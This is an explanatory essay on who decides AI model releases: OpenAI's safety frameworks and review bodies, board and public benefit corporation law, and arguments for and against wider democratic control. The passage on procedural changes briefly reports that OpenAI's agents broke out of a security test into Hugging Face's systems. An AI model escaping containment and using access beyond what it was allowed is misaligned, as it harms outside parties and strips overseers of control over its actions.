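# Who decides when AI models are released: company boards and proposals for democratic control

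## How a company decides to release an AI model

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to write text and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on its own. Before the public can use a new model, someone inside the company has to make a deployment decision, which is a decision to release a model, widen access to it, hold it back or withdraw it. These decisions affect even people who have no dealings with the company. For example, a model that finds holes in software helps both the staff who defend a hospital's network and the people attacking it. Patients, users and workers do not choose the chief executives and boards of directors who make these decisions. The boards are chosen by shareholders, founders and, in two unusual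 cases, a nonprofit and a trust.

Most of the leading developers have published safety frameworks, which are rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before training or release continues. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found recurring commitments on when to test models, when to halt development because a model has dangerous abilities and the protections against them aren't ready, and who oversees the process.

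### One release, from testing to withdrawal

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has set out its procedure in two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, of 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under new laws in California and the European Union. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. Only an appendix to the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach, explains who decides. The newer document counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the older one's threshold starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

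**Testing.** OpenAI staff first run automated tests on the model, with warning levels set in advance. They use a version that almost never refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model. They can add slower tests, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. The *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by giving a novice real help with a known biological weapon, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development. OpenAI invites outside testers "when available and feasible".

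The test results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safeguards Report sets out how the model could cause severe harm, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. Other employees may ask for a summary of the results and report suspected breaches of the rules, but they cannot stop a release.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or, if it finds the safeguards too weak, propose better ones or a narrower release. The SAG also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair. OpenAI also says the SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning that management may decide without it.

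The chief executive or the designated person makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds protections that reduce the risk. OpenAI itself judges what level of risk is acceptable. It also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its protections stronger than the rival's, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

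The Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The appendix does not require the committee's approval for a release, so the committee may review a decision before the launch, after it or not at all. For the European Union, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees the same risks.

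A launch can involve several decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI's early tests could not rule out that a model named Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying subscribers and developers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers.

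OpenAI published the main account of the safety work on launch day, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a public report on a model's tests and protections, and this one includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged when Astra had crossed it, specified the safeguards for that level and judged them good enough.

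Neither framework contains a procedure for withdrawing a model after release. OpenAI has an incident response plan, under which its teams investigate and contain problems, and the SAG can handle urgent risks on a fast track. The company also considers every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models. Presumably, the chief executive would decide on a withdrawal, as on a release, and the board could order one under its general power to reverse decisions.

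Parts of this procedure are changing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own, broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Who does the testing is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

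In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described an additional step before models can be used. A model now needs a safety review before OpenAI's own staff may use it for practical work, and another before it goes to anyone outside the company. This is an improvement, since the Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The wording on oversight is still loose: the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC.

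### What a board does, and for whom

A board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the company's largest plans, but it does not run the company from day to day. Most directors have other jobs and meet several times a year, so they learn about a new model largely from the executives they are supposed to supervise.

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting with one vote per share, and can usually remove them with a majority of the votes. Supervoting shares carry more votes than their economic stake would give them. If a company has 100 shares and its founder holds ten with ten votes each, while the other 90 carry one vote each, the founder owns a tenth of the company but casts 100 of the 190 votes. That is almost 53 per cent, which is normally enough to choose the entire board. A nonprofit has no shareholders.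 Its directors commonly elect their own successors, unless its rules give the choice to members or an outside body.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully, but whom or what they must serve depends on the kind of organisation. Directors of an ordinary company have traditionally had to maximise value for the stockholders, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). Courts give them wide discretion over how to do this. A board can delay a risky model because a disaster would ruin the business, but its decision is harder to defend in court if it gives up profit purely for the sake of people outside the company. Directors of a nonprofit must serve its charitable purpose. A state attorney general can go to court to enforce this duty, but members of the public generally cannot.

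A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, as is the OpenAI company that builds and sells the models. For the most part, this form does not give the public a claim on the company, despite its name.

The relevant law is that of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation follows ordinary corporate law except where special rules differ, and none of those rules gives anyone outside the company a vote. Stockholders still elect the board unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors must weigh the interests of affected people, but the statute expressly denies that this requirement creates any duty to them. A director who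 makes an informed decision, with no personal interest in it, meets the standard unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of the result. Few release decisions seem likely to fail that test.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the board's duty to balance interests, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, alone or together. In a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. In a company worth $500 billion, 2 per cent is $10 billion, so a stock market listing would allow far more investors to sue. People without shares still could not. Someone injured by a model may still have a claim under other law, such as the law on defective products, but that claim concerns the injury and not how the board balanced interests.

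A public benefit corporation (PBC) must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public purpose, but it has to publish that report only if its own charter or bylaws require it. The PBC form does protect cautious directors, since the board can hold back a profitable model for the public's sake and defend that choice in court. People outside the company cannot force the board to hold a model back.

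### Being told, advising, stopping, dismissing

Debates about AI governance often run together four powers that can belong to four different groups of people.

The weakest power is the power to be informed. The public has it when OpenAI publishes a system card, and so does an employee who asks for a summary of the tests. The SAG has the power to advise, as does an outside laboratory when OpenAI asks for its opinion. Advice can strongly influence the decision in practice, but the chief executive can still disregard it.

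A veto over a release is different in kind because its holder does not have to persuade anybody. At OpenAI, the chief executive can refuse a release, and the SSC can delay or stop one. A board's power to dismiss the chief executive is a clumsy safety control, though it looks like the greatest of the four powers, since a chief executive who fears for the job will listen. A board that objects to one launch may not want to lose the person who runs everything else, and dismissal after a launch does not undo the launch. Dismissal also depends on the weakest power, being informed, because directors who have not heard about a danger will neither veto the model nor dismiss anyone over it.

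Titles are a poor guide to which of the four powers somebody holds, and "oversight" can mean any of them. An outside evaluator with a desk in the building and full access to the model may still have only the power to be informed, perhaps with a right to publish.

### Who can say no?

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes three questions for identifying who has power over an AI model, regardless of job titles. The first is who inside the organisation can stop the model's training or release, rather than only recommend a stop or request a delay, and which named person is accountable for approving it. The second is who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what that person can do if they disagree. At most laboratories today, according to the paper, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. The third is whether anyone can still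 check the systems once AI helps to build new ones faster than people can review them.

They accept an answer only if it includes an identifiable person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a way to stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation. If the organisation has done neither, it can say so instead. Without such an answer, they regard the power to stop as "a claim, not a fact". Their example is Credit Suisse. The Swiss financial regulator had voiced concerns about the bank for years and had used many of its broad powers, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

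Frequent stops may mean that a supervisor is alert or that the work reaching the supervisor is bad, so the number of stops does not show how well supervision works. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a better measure is the number of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them, before a stop became necessary. They do not claim to have shown that their proposals would make AI safer, and three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. But the test does not depend on their proposals. It requires only evidence that a power works, and it is fair to expect that evidence from a company that offers the power as a reason to trust it.

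OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated and identifies the office that decides, but it does not commit the company to publishing how often the chief executive overrules the Safety Advisory Group or how often the board reverses the chief executive. When OpenAI writes about individual models, it tends to use "we" rather than name the decision-maker. In November 2026 it wrote of "holding back models like GPT‑6.1 Astra" when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This indicates that OpenAI has held back at least one model, but the company did not specify in that sentence whether the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board's Safety and Security Committee made the decision. The system card for two later models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, uses "we determined" to introduce the finding that both had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

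## The argument that too few people decide, and the replies

The public did not elect the people who make OpenAI's decisions. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged the problem in 2016, when he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to "allow wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". He said that if he were outside the project, he would wonder why its leaders got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI has no such board today. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* who had elected him and Altman. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

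The argument behind Cooper's question has three premises:

1. Deployment decisions impose large risks and changes on billions of people.
2. Those people have not consented, and they cannot remove the people who decide.
3. The people who decide are few and unlike the public.

Critics conclude that the decisions lack legitimacy and may overlook harms. Legitimacy is the right to decide for other people, which a board could lack even if it decided well. The claim about overlooked harms is a prediction about the quality of decisions, and evidence could refute it.

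Companies also talk of "democratising AI", but they often mean only making the technology more accessible, as the political scientists Erman and Furendal point out in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. *Democratising AI* (2023), by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, separates four meanings of the term: more people use AI, more people build it, more people share the profits, or more people have power over how it is governed. A company could give everyone a free chatbot and still make every deployment decision itself.

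### Risks and changes for billions of people

Much of the evidence that the stakes are high comes from the companies. Anthropic has warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Amodei told CBS that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Some people in Silicon Valley think he exaggerates to promote his business, and Dossier's *The Midterms and AI's Credibility Problem* asks why he keeps building AI if it is so dangerous. He may be exaggerating, but a company that publishes such warnings can hardly defend its own authority by calling them overblown.

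The premise is strongest for a model with a new and dangerous ability, such as GPT-6 Astra's in cybersecurity. It is much weaker for a slightly better translation tool, which changes little, or when a rival is about to release a similar model, because one company's decision then mainly affects the timing.

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in making it. Erman and Furendal use a version in which an arrangement is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have a direct or indirect say, on equal terms. Taken literally, the principle would give everyone in the world a vote on every major model. Someone who may lose their livelihood would have the same vote as someone who will get slightly better spelling suggestions. Nobody can know exactly whom a release will affect until after it happens.

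A narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people the decision-maker can force to obey. On this view an AI company owes the public much less, because a user can close ChatGPT while a citizen cannot opt out of the criminal law. But the rule handles risk badly. It would give no say to the neighbours of a plant that stores explosives, since the plant's owner gives them no orders.

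The broad principle seems closer to the truth for dangerous models, provided that having "a say" does not always mean voting on the decision itself. People can also elect somebody to decide for them, or have a right to challenge the decision.

### Consent and removal

Chatbot users give limited consent when they accept the terms of service. A hospital patient whose records an attacker steals with a model's help has agreed to nothing, and cannot vote out the company's directors. Anthropic concedes that being a public benefit corporation "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders". It set up its trust partly for that reason, but the public does not elect the trustees either.

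Members of the public have been able to buy Anthropic shares since the company's stock market listing in November 2026, but this does not let them remove the people in charge. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove a majority of the board, and Founder LLC, the entity through which the seven co-founders vote, holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. An investor who bought every ordinary share would have the other 49.9 per cent.

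People can be held to account in ways other than dismissal. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue for contestability, which means that the public should be able to challenge decisions and the system should have to respond. For example, a resident can contest a planning decision in court without having had a vote on it.

Cohen and Suzor set three conditions. People must be able to organise, since few individuals have the time or technical knowledge to challenge a company alone. Power must be divided, so that the people who made a decision are not the only judges of it. And the public needs information that does not come solely from the company.

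OpenAI's release procedure does best on information, because its system cards include outside evaluations. It does badly on the division of power, because OpenAI applies its own thresholds. The procedure gives patients' groups and trade unions no right to object to a release and receive an answer.

Cohen and Suzor do not think company-run consultations can fill this gap. The company picks the questions, may leave out the contentious ones, and decides which recommendations are feasible. Even an apparent consensus can hide the fact that some people were never consulted. Cohen and Suzor want contestability as well as public participation.

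### Eighteen people at two companies

The table below lists the people in the top governing positions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation has eight directors and appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models. The Information gives the Foundation directors' professions. Financial Express reported that Anthropic's prospectus names six directors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees and one vacancy. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) worked out who had elected each Anthropic director before the listing. The country given is where each person mainly works, which may differ from their citizenship.

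| Body | Person | Profession | Country | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (8 directors) | Bret Taylor, chair | Co-founder of the software company Sierra, former co-chief executive of Salesforce | United States | The Foundation's board |
| OpenAI Foundation | Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | United States | The Foundation's board |
| OpenAI Foundation | Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | United States | The Foundation's board |
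| OpenAI Foundation | Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | United States | The Foundation's board |
| OpenAI Foundation | Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | United States | The Foundation's board |
| OpenAI Foundation | Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former director of the National Security Agency | United States | The Foundation's board |
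| OpenAI Foundation | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chief executive of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners | United States | The Foundation's board |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | United States | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic board (6 directors) | Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | United States | Common shareholders |
| Anthropic board | Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic | United States | Common shareholders |
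| Anthropic board | Yasmin Razavi | Investor at Spark Capital | United States | Preferred shareholders |
| Anthropic board | Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | United States | LTBT |
| Anthropic board | Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, former White House official | United States | LTBT |
| Anthropic board | Vas Narasimhan | Physician, chief executive of Novartis | Switzerland | LTBT |
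| LTBT (4 trustees) | Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | United States | Existing trustees |
| LTBT | Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the think tank Center for a New American Security | United States | Existing trustees |
| LTBT | Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | United States | Existing trustees |
| LTBT | Chris Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard University | United States | Existing trustees |

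Seventeen of the eighteen people work mainly in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population. Four are women. A random draw of eighteen people from a population that was half female would include four or fewer women about 1.5 per cent of the time. The table lists eleven of the fourteen directors as company executives or investors. All eighteen people got their seats from shareholders, the trust or existing members of the same body, although the trustees consult Anthropic before choosing a new trustee.

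The people who decide are few and unlike the public. How much that matters depends on what "representative" means. It can mean having authority to act for people, given by them or by someone entitled to give it. A lawyer can represent a child in court in this sense without resembling the child. "Representative" can also mean resembling the population, as the members of a focus group may closely do, even though nobody has authorised them to decide anything.

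Erman and Furendal argue that AI companies lack the authority to decide on the public's behalf because nobody has given it to them, directly or indirectly. By contrast, European citizens elect the European Parliament directly, and their governments appoint the European Commission. A company would lack this authority even if it were fully open and passed on citizens' concerns faithfully. The same holds for Anthropic's trustees, who are supposed to protect humanity's long-term interests but have no public mandate to do so.

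This line of argument still allows unelected bodies to have authority. Erman and Furendal's example is the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose mandate to monitor humanitarian law comes from states, through the Geneva Conventions. In principle, elected governments could give an AI oversight body authority in the same way, even if its members were not at all representative of the population.

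### Who goes missing from a small board

Whether directors resemble the public still matters for the claim about overlooked harms, because people tend to notice problems that they or their neighbours have lived with. A deaf director might ask how a voice assistant handles deaf users' speech before anyone else thought of it.

Simple arithmetic shows how easily a small body leaves a group out, even with no bias at all in the selection. Suppose a group forms a share p of the population, and n members are drawn at random. Each draw misses the group with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a group that forms 10 per cent of the population, this gives:

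| Members drawn at random | Chance that the group is absent |
|---|---|
| 7 | 48% |
| 11 | 31% |
| 100 | under 0.01% |

Proposals to involve a hundred or more citizens, such as those of the political theorist Hélène Landemore, benefit from this effect. But a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would still be absent from 37 per cent of randomly chosen panels of 100, unless the organisers reserved places for it. Being present also doesn't guarantee influence, since one member of an eleven-person body can notice a harm, describe it clearly and still lose the vote ten to one.

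Board members know each other's circles and look for people with similar experience, whereas the formula assumes random selection. For most groups, the chance of having no one on the board is therefore probably higher than the formula gives.

### Would a larger group judge better?

The best-known mathematical argument for larger groups is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and makes mistakes independently of the others, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

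With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right if all three are (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432). Together that makes 64.8 per cent, already better than a single voter. The same calculation for larger groups gives these results:

| Each member is right | Majority of 7 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
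| 40% of the time | 29% | 2% |
| 60% of the time | 71% | 98% |
| 80% of the time | 97% | over 99.9% |

Supporters of wider participation can cite the middle row, although seven experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time do almost as well as 101 citizens who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The top row counts against wider participation, because if a technical question misleads most people, a bigger group is almost sure to get it wrong.

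The theorem also fails when people make the same mistakes. For example, 101 citizens might all learn about a model from one company briefing. Three times in four the briefing is sound and each citizen is right 70 per cent of the time, but otherwise it is misleading and each is right only 30 per cent of the time. Each citizen is still right 60 per cent of the time on average. But the majority is right only when the briefing is sound, which is 75 per cent of the time instead of the 98 per cent expected if their errors were independent, and adding another thousand citizens would not improve on that.

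The same weakness affects a board whose members share a profession, a country and a source of information, so a board of fourteen may provide fewer than fourteen independent opinions. On this reasoning, adding people who would make different mistakes helps more than just adding people, and independent information helps both kinds of body.

A deployment decision involves factual questions, such as whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, and value questions, such as how much risk the public should bear for a better model. The theorem doesn't help anyone with the value questions, because they don't have correct answers in the same sense that factual questions do.

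### Expertise, speed and secrecy

Perhaps the most natural reply is that these decisions are hard and the people making them know what they are doing. KSL reported that Anthropic's prospectus calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, has called for "an inclusive set of people" on AI companies' boards, including members of the public. The Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies*, which quotes him, warns that such members could be disruptive and that other directors might find them a nuisance before seeing any benefit.

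Expertise matters for the tests, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the present boards, because few of the eighteen people in the table are AI researchers. A former central banker, a lawyer and a co-founder of Netflix have to rely on specialists to explain a model's dangers, and members of the public could do the same.

Specialists also have no special authority over how much danger is worth accepting. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that in October 2026 Altman argued the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. That is a reasonable position to argue for, but it is a value judgement made on behalf of the people who will be harmed.

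Amodei has himself rejected the argument from efficiency when it is used to justify government by AI. In November 2026 he denied wanting AI systems to govern people and compared the case for it to old claims that autocracy produces faster and better decisions. Even if that were true, he wrote, nobody should trade legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency or safety, according to Infobae's *Ceder la gobernanza a la IA es una mala idea* (2026). The same principle seems to apply to decisions made by company founders.

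The need for speed is a stronger objection to public involvement in emergencies than in setting rules. If a model starts helping attackers, somebody must be able to shut it off that day, and an assembly of a hundred people would be too slow. But the rules about which risks are acceptable can be settled over months, well before any particular launch, so the public could help set them and leave emergencies to the staff.

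Secrecy is a harder problem, because whoever reviews a dangerous model may learn how to misuse it, along with trade secrets and unfixed security holes. Larger bodies are also more likely to leak. If each member has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking something, the chance of a leak is about 7 per cent for a body of seven and 63 per cent for a body of a hundred. Trial juries and parliamentary intelligence committees show that outsiders can handle confidential material, but both are small. There is therefore a trade-off between including more people and showing them everything. One partial solution is to let a large group set the policy from public evidence while a few cleared members inspect the models and report back.

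### Customers as voters

Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, replies that the market is the real vote and that voters would stop progress. People who dislike how a company behaves can switch to a competitor, and a company that loses enough customers will have to change. This does give users some power, which they can use without waiting for an election or needing a committee to speak for them.

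But customers influence a company through what they spend, so some have far more influence than others. In late 2025, about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, CBS News reported. An employee may use Claude, Anthropic's model, because the employer bought it, perhaps to replace employees. People who never use the product can't stop buying it in protest, though they may bear as much of the risk as anyone. Customers also respond only to what they can see. They notice when a model refuses too many harmless requests, but can hardly tell whether the company cut a week from its biosecurity tests.

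### Himmelreich's case against "democratising AI"

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes the most thorough case against wider participation. He accepts that democracy matters for AI but objects to the demand that more people should take part, more directly, in more decisions about its design and use.

He argues first that AI developers face no special demand for legitimacy. Governments need democratic authority because they force people to obey, and most AI developers do not. This reasoning underlies the all-subjected principle, and it has some force. Most people would insist on a law about what a chemical company may release into the river, but not on electing its directors. If AI models are like chemicals, the missing element is regulation rather than an elected board.

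Himmelreich also considers new forms of participation redundant because legislatures, courts and agencies already govern technology. The strength of this objection depends on what those institutions have done. When Amodei spoke to CBS in 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety.

He also objects that participation takes time, and people with money and flexible jobs have more of it, so an open process can give more influence to those who already have it. Cohen and Suzor recognise the same difficulty, which is one reason they want to help groups pool their resources. Choosing participants by lot and paying them would reduce the imbalance, but someone would still have to fund this for every important decision at every company. That expense seems a good reason to reserve such processes for the few decisions with very large stakes.

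Himmelreich also thinks participants can be short-sighted. People who are asked about one system may overlook its side effects or the claims of people who are absent. Company boards have the same problem, with the added difficulty that they are judging their own business. He also doubts that participation is the right response to the injustices that motivate the demand for it. For example, a biased hiring tool calls for a remedy against bias, which participation may not provide.

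He proposes instead to make existing government institutions more democratic. This leaves much of the original argument unanswered, because he mainly disputes who should constrain a company's founders and does not show that the founders are entitled to set the level of public risk.

### Elected governments

Amodei gives a similar answer. After conceding that nobody had elected him, he told Cooper that this was one reason he had always advocated "responsible and thoughtful regulation of the technology". On this view, companies should run themselves within limits set by representatives whom voters can remove. Democracies already treat aircraft, medicines and banks this way, and nobody would have to work out how to hold a global election for a company's board.

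Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) objects that Amodei conveniently favours regulation that Anthropic can afford. Large firms can pay for lawyers and tests that might ruin a small competitor. The suspicion is fair, but it shows only that a company's support for a rule is poor evidence of the rule's merits, and legislators would still have to judge the rule itself.

A more serious difficulty is that companies help shape the politics that is supposed to control them. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by the AI industry, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in all. The two biggest networks of this kind spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primary elections, then largely stopped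 once it became clear how the public felt about AI and data centres. Voters therefore had some influence, and supporters of tougher rules had wealthy donors too. But voters do not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their vote, so legislators can learn little from an election about what the public wants done with a particular model.

National elections also leave out most of the people affected. American voters could in theory control OpenAI and Anthropic through Congress, but a nurse in Kenya or a programmer in India could not, even though a model released in San Francisco reaches both. Their governments can regulate its use at home but have little power over whether it exists.

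Elected governments still have the best claim to set binding limits, because only they have authority that citizens gave them and can take back. But while Congress has set few limits, a company that points to it as the proper authority needs some other justification for its own decisions.

### What majorities want

The last objection, from people who worry about safety, is that the public might want less caution than the companies do if it gained control. Voters might prefer a cheaper assistant or a faster search for new medicines to protection against a disaster that has never happened. People who support public control only because they expect it to slow AI down could therefore be disappointed.

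American polls in 2026, by contrast, found majority support for constraints on AI development. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Dossier reported a July Gallup survey in which only 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

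The wording limits what readers can conclude from these numbers. The pause, as Austin describes it, covers both AI development and data centres, and someone might oppose a data centre only because of their electricity bill. Quinnipiac's wording is better because it mentions a downside, but "slows down" is vague and sounds fairly mild. People might answer differently if asked about delaying a cancer drug by a year. None of these results shows whether people want to choose the decision-makers themselves, and all of them come from Americans.

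The polls are good evidence that most Americans want more safeguards than they think they have, but weak evidence of how a public body would vote on a specific model after hearing from its makers, its likely users and the people it might harm.

A majority can also be wrong about a minority, whether or not it favours caution. Cohen and Suzor point out that a majority may never recognise a threat that falls mostly on a marginalised group. If a model worked well for nine people in ten and exposed the tenth to harassment, a fair vote could approve its release. The tenth person would need a right to challenge the release without having to persuade the other nine.

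## OpenAI: a nonprofit board with a safety committee

A nonprofit controls the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to help pay for its research, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both.

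In late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a business with shares and no cap on profits, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. That December OpenAI proposed to let the company run itself and make the nonprofit a separate charity for health care, education and science. The nonprofit would then have lost its power over releases.

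Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, could object. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Only Delaware's voters elect the state's attorney general, but nobody else in the negotiations had a better claim to represent people elsewhere.

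Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Critics still objected. OpenAI (2025) replied in a May letter to Bonta that it was complying fully with the law and that many of the critics' legal arguments failed when the facts were presented fairly. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, was making some of the same arguments in court. He later lost (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*). The restructuring went through on 28 October 2025.

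### Owning a quarter, appointing everyone

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. At the closing the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

The Foundation's share has probably shrunk since then. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If the company issued new shares for the whole amount, the Foundation's stake would have fallen from 26 per cent to about 22 per cent. This estimate comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups and lawyers that campaigned against the restructuring. Its publications are advocacy but cite the underlying documents closely.

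The Foundation owns about a quarter of the equity but chooses all of the company's directors, because it holds a special type of share, called Class N, that carries the sole right to appoint them. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Foundation had ceded "74% control", which confuses owning shares with choosing directors.

The OpenAI Foundation can replace directors at any time, as OpenAI says, but other shareholders can remove some too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a rule in the company's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, as long as shareholders other than the Foundation do not remove more than a third of the board in twelve months. Assuming one vote per share, if the Foundation voted its 26 per cent against a removal, the others would need about 90 per cent of the remaining shares, which they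 could not reach without Microsoft. The Foundation would choose the replacement, so investors could remove a director they found too cautious but could not install their own.

The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI presents this as a way to give the Foundation more money as the company grows. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when the public might need caution, and that it could bias release decisions. The incentive is real, but it seems unlikely to decide any one launch, because a few months' delay has little effect on a share price 15 years away.

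### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The conditions are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI and Bonta's office signed on 27 October 2025. Delaware announced largely matching commitments the next day. These are the terms that bear on releases:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, for as long as it holds its Class N shares. |
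| Mission only | On safety and security, the company's directors consider OpenAI's mission and no other interest, including shareholders' money. |
| Place of the SSC | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation and not to the company. |
| Approval | A contract gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. |
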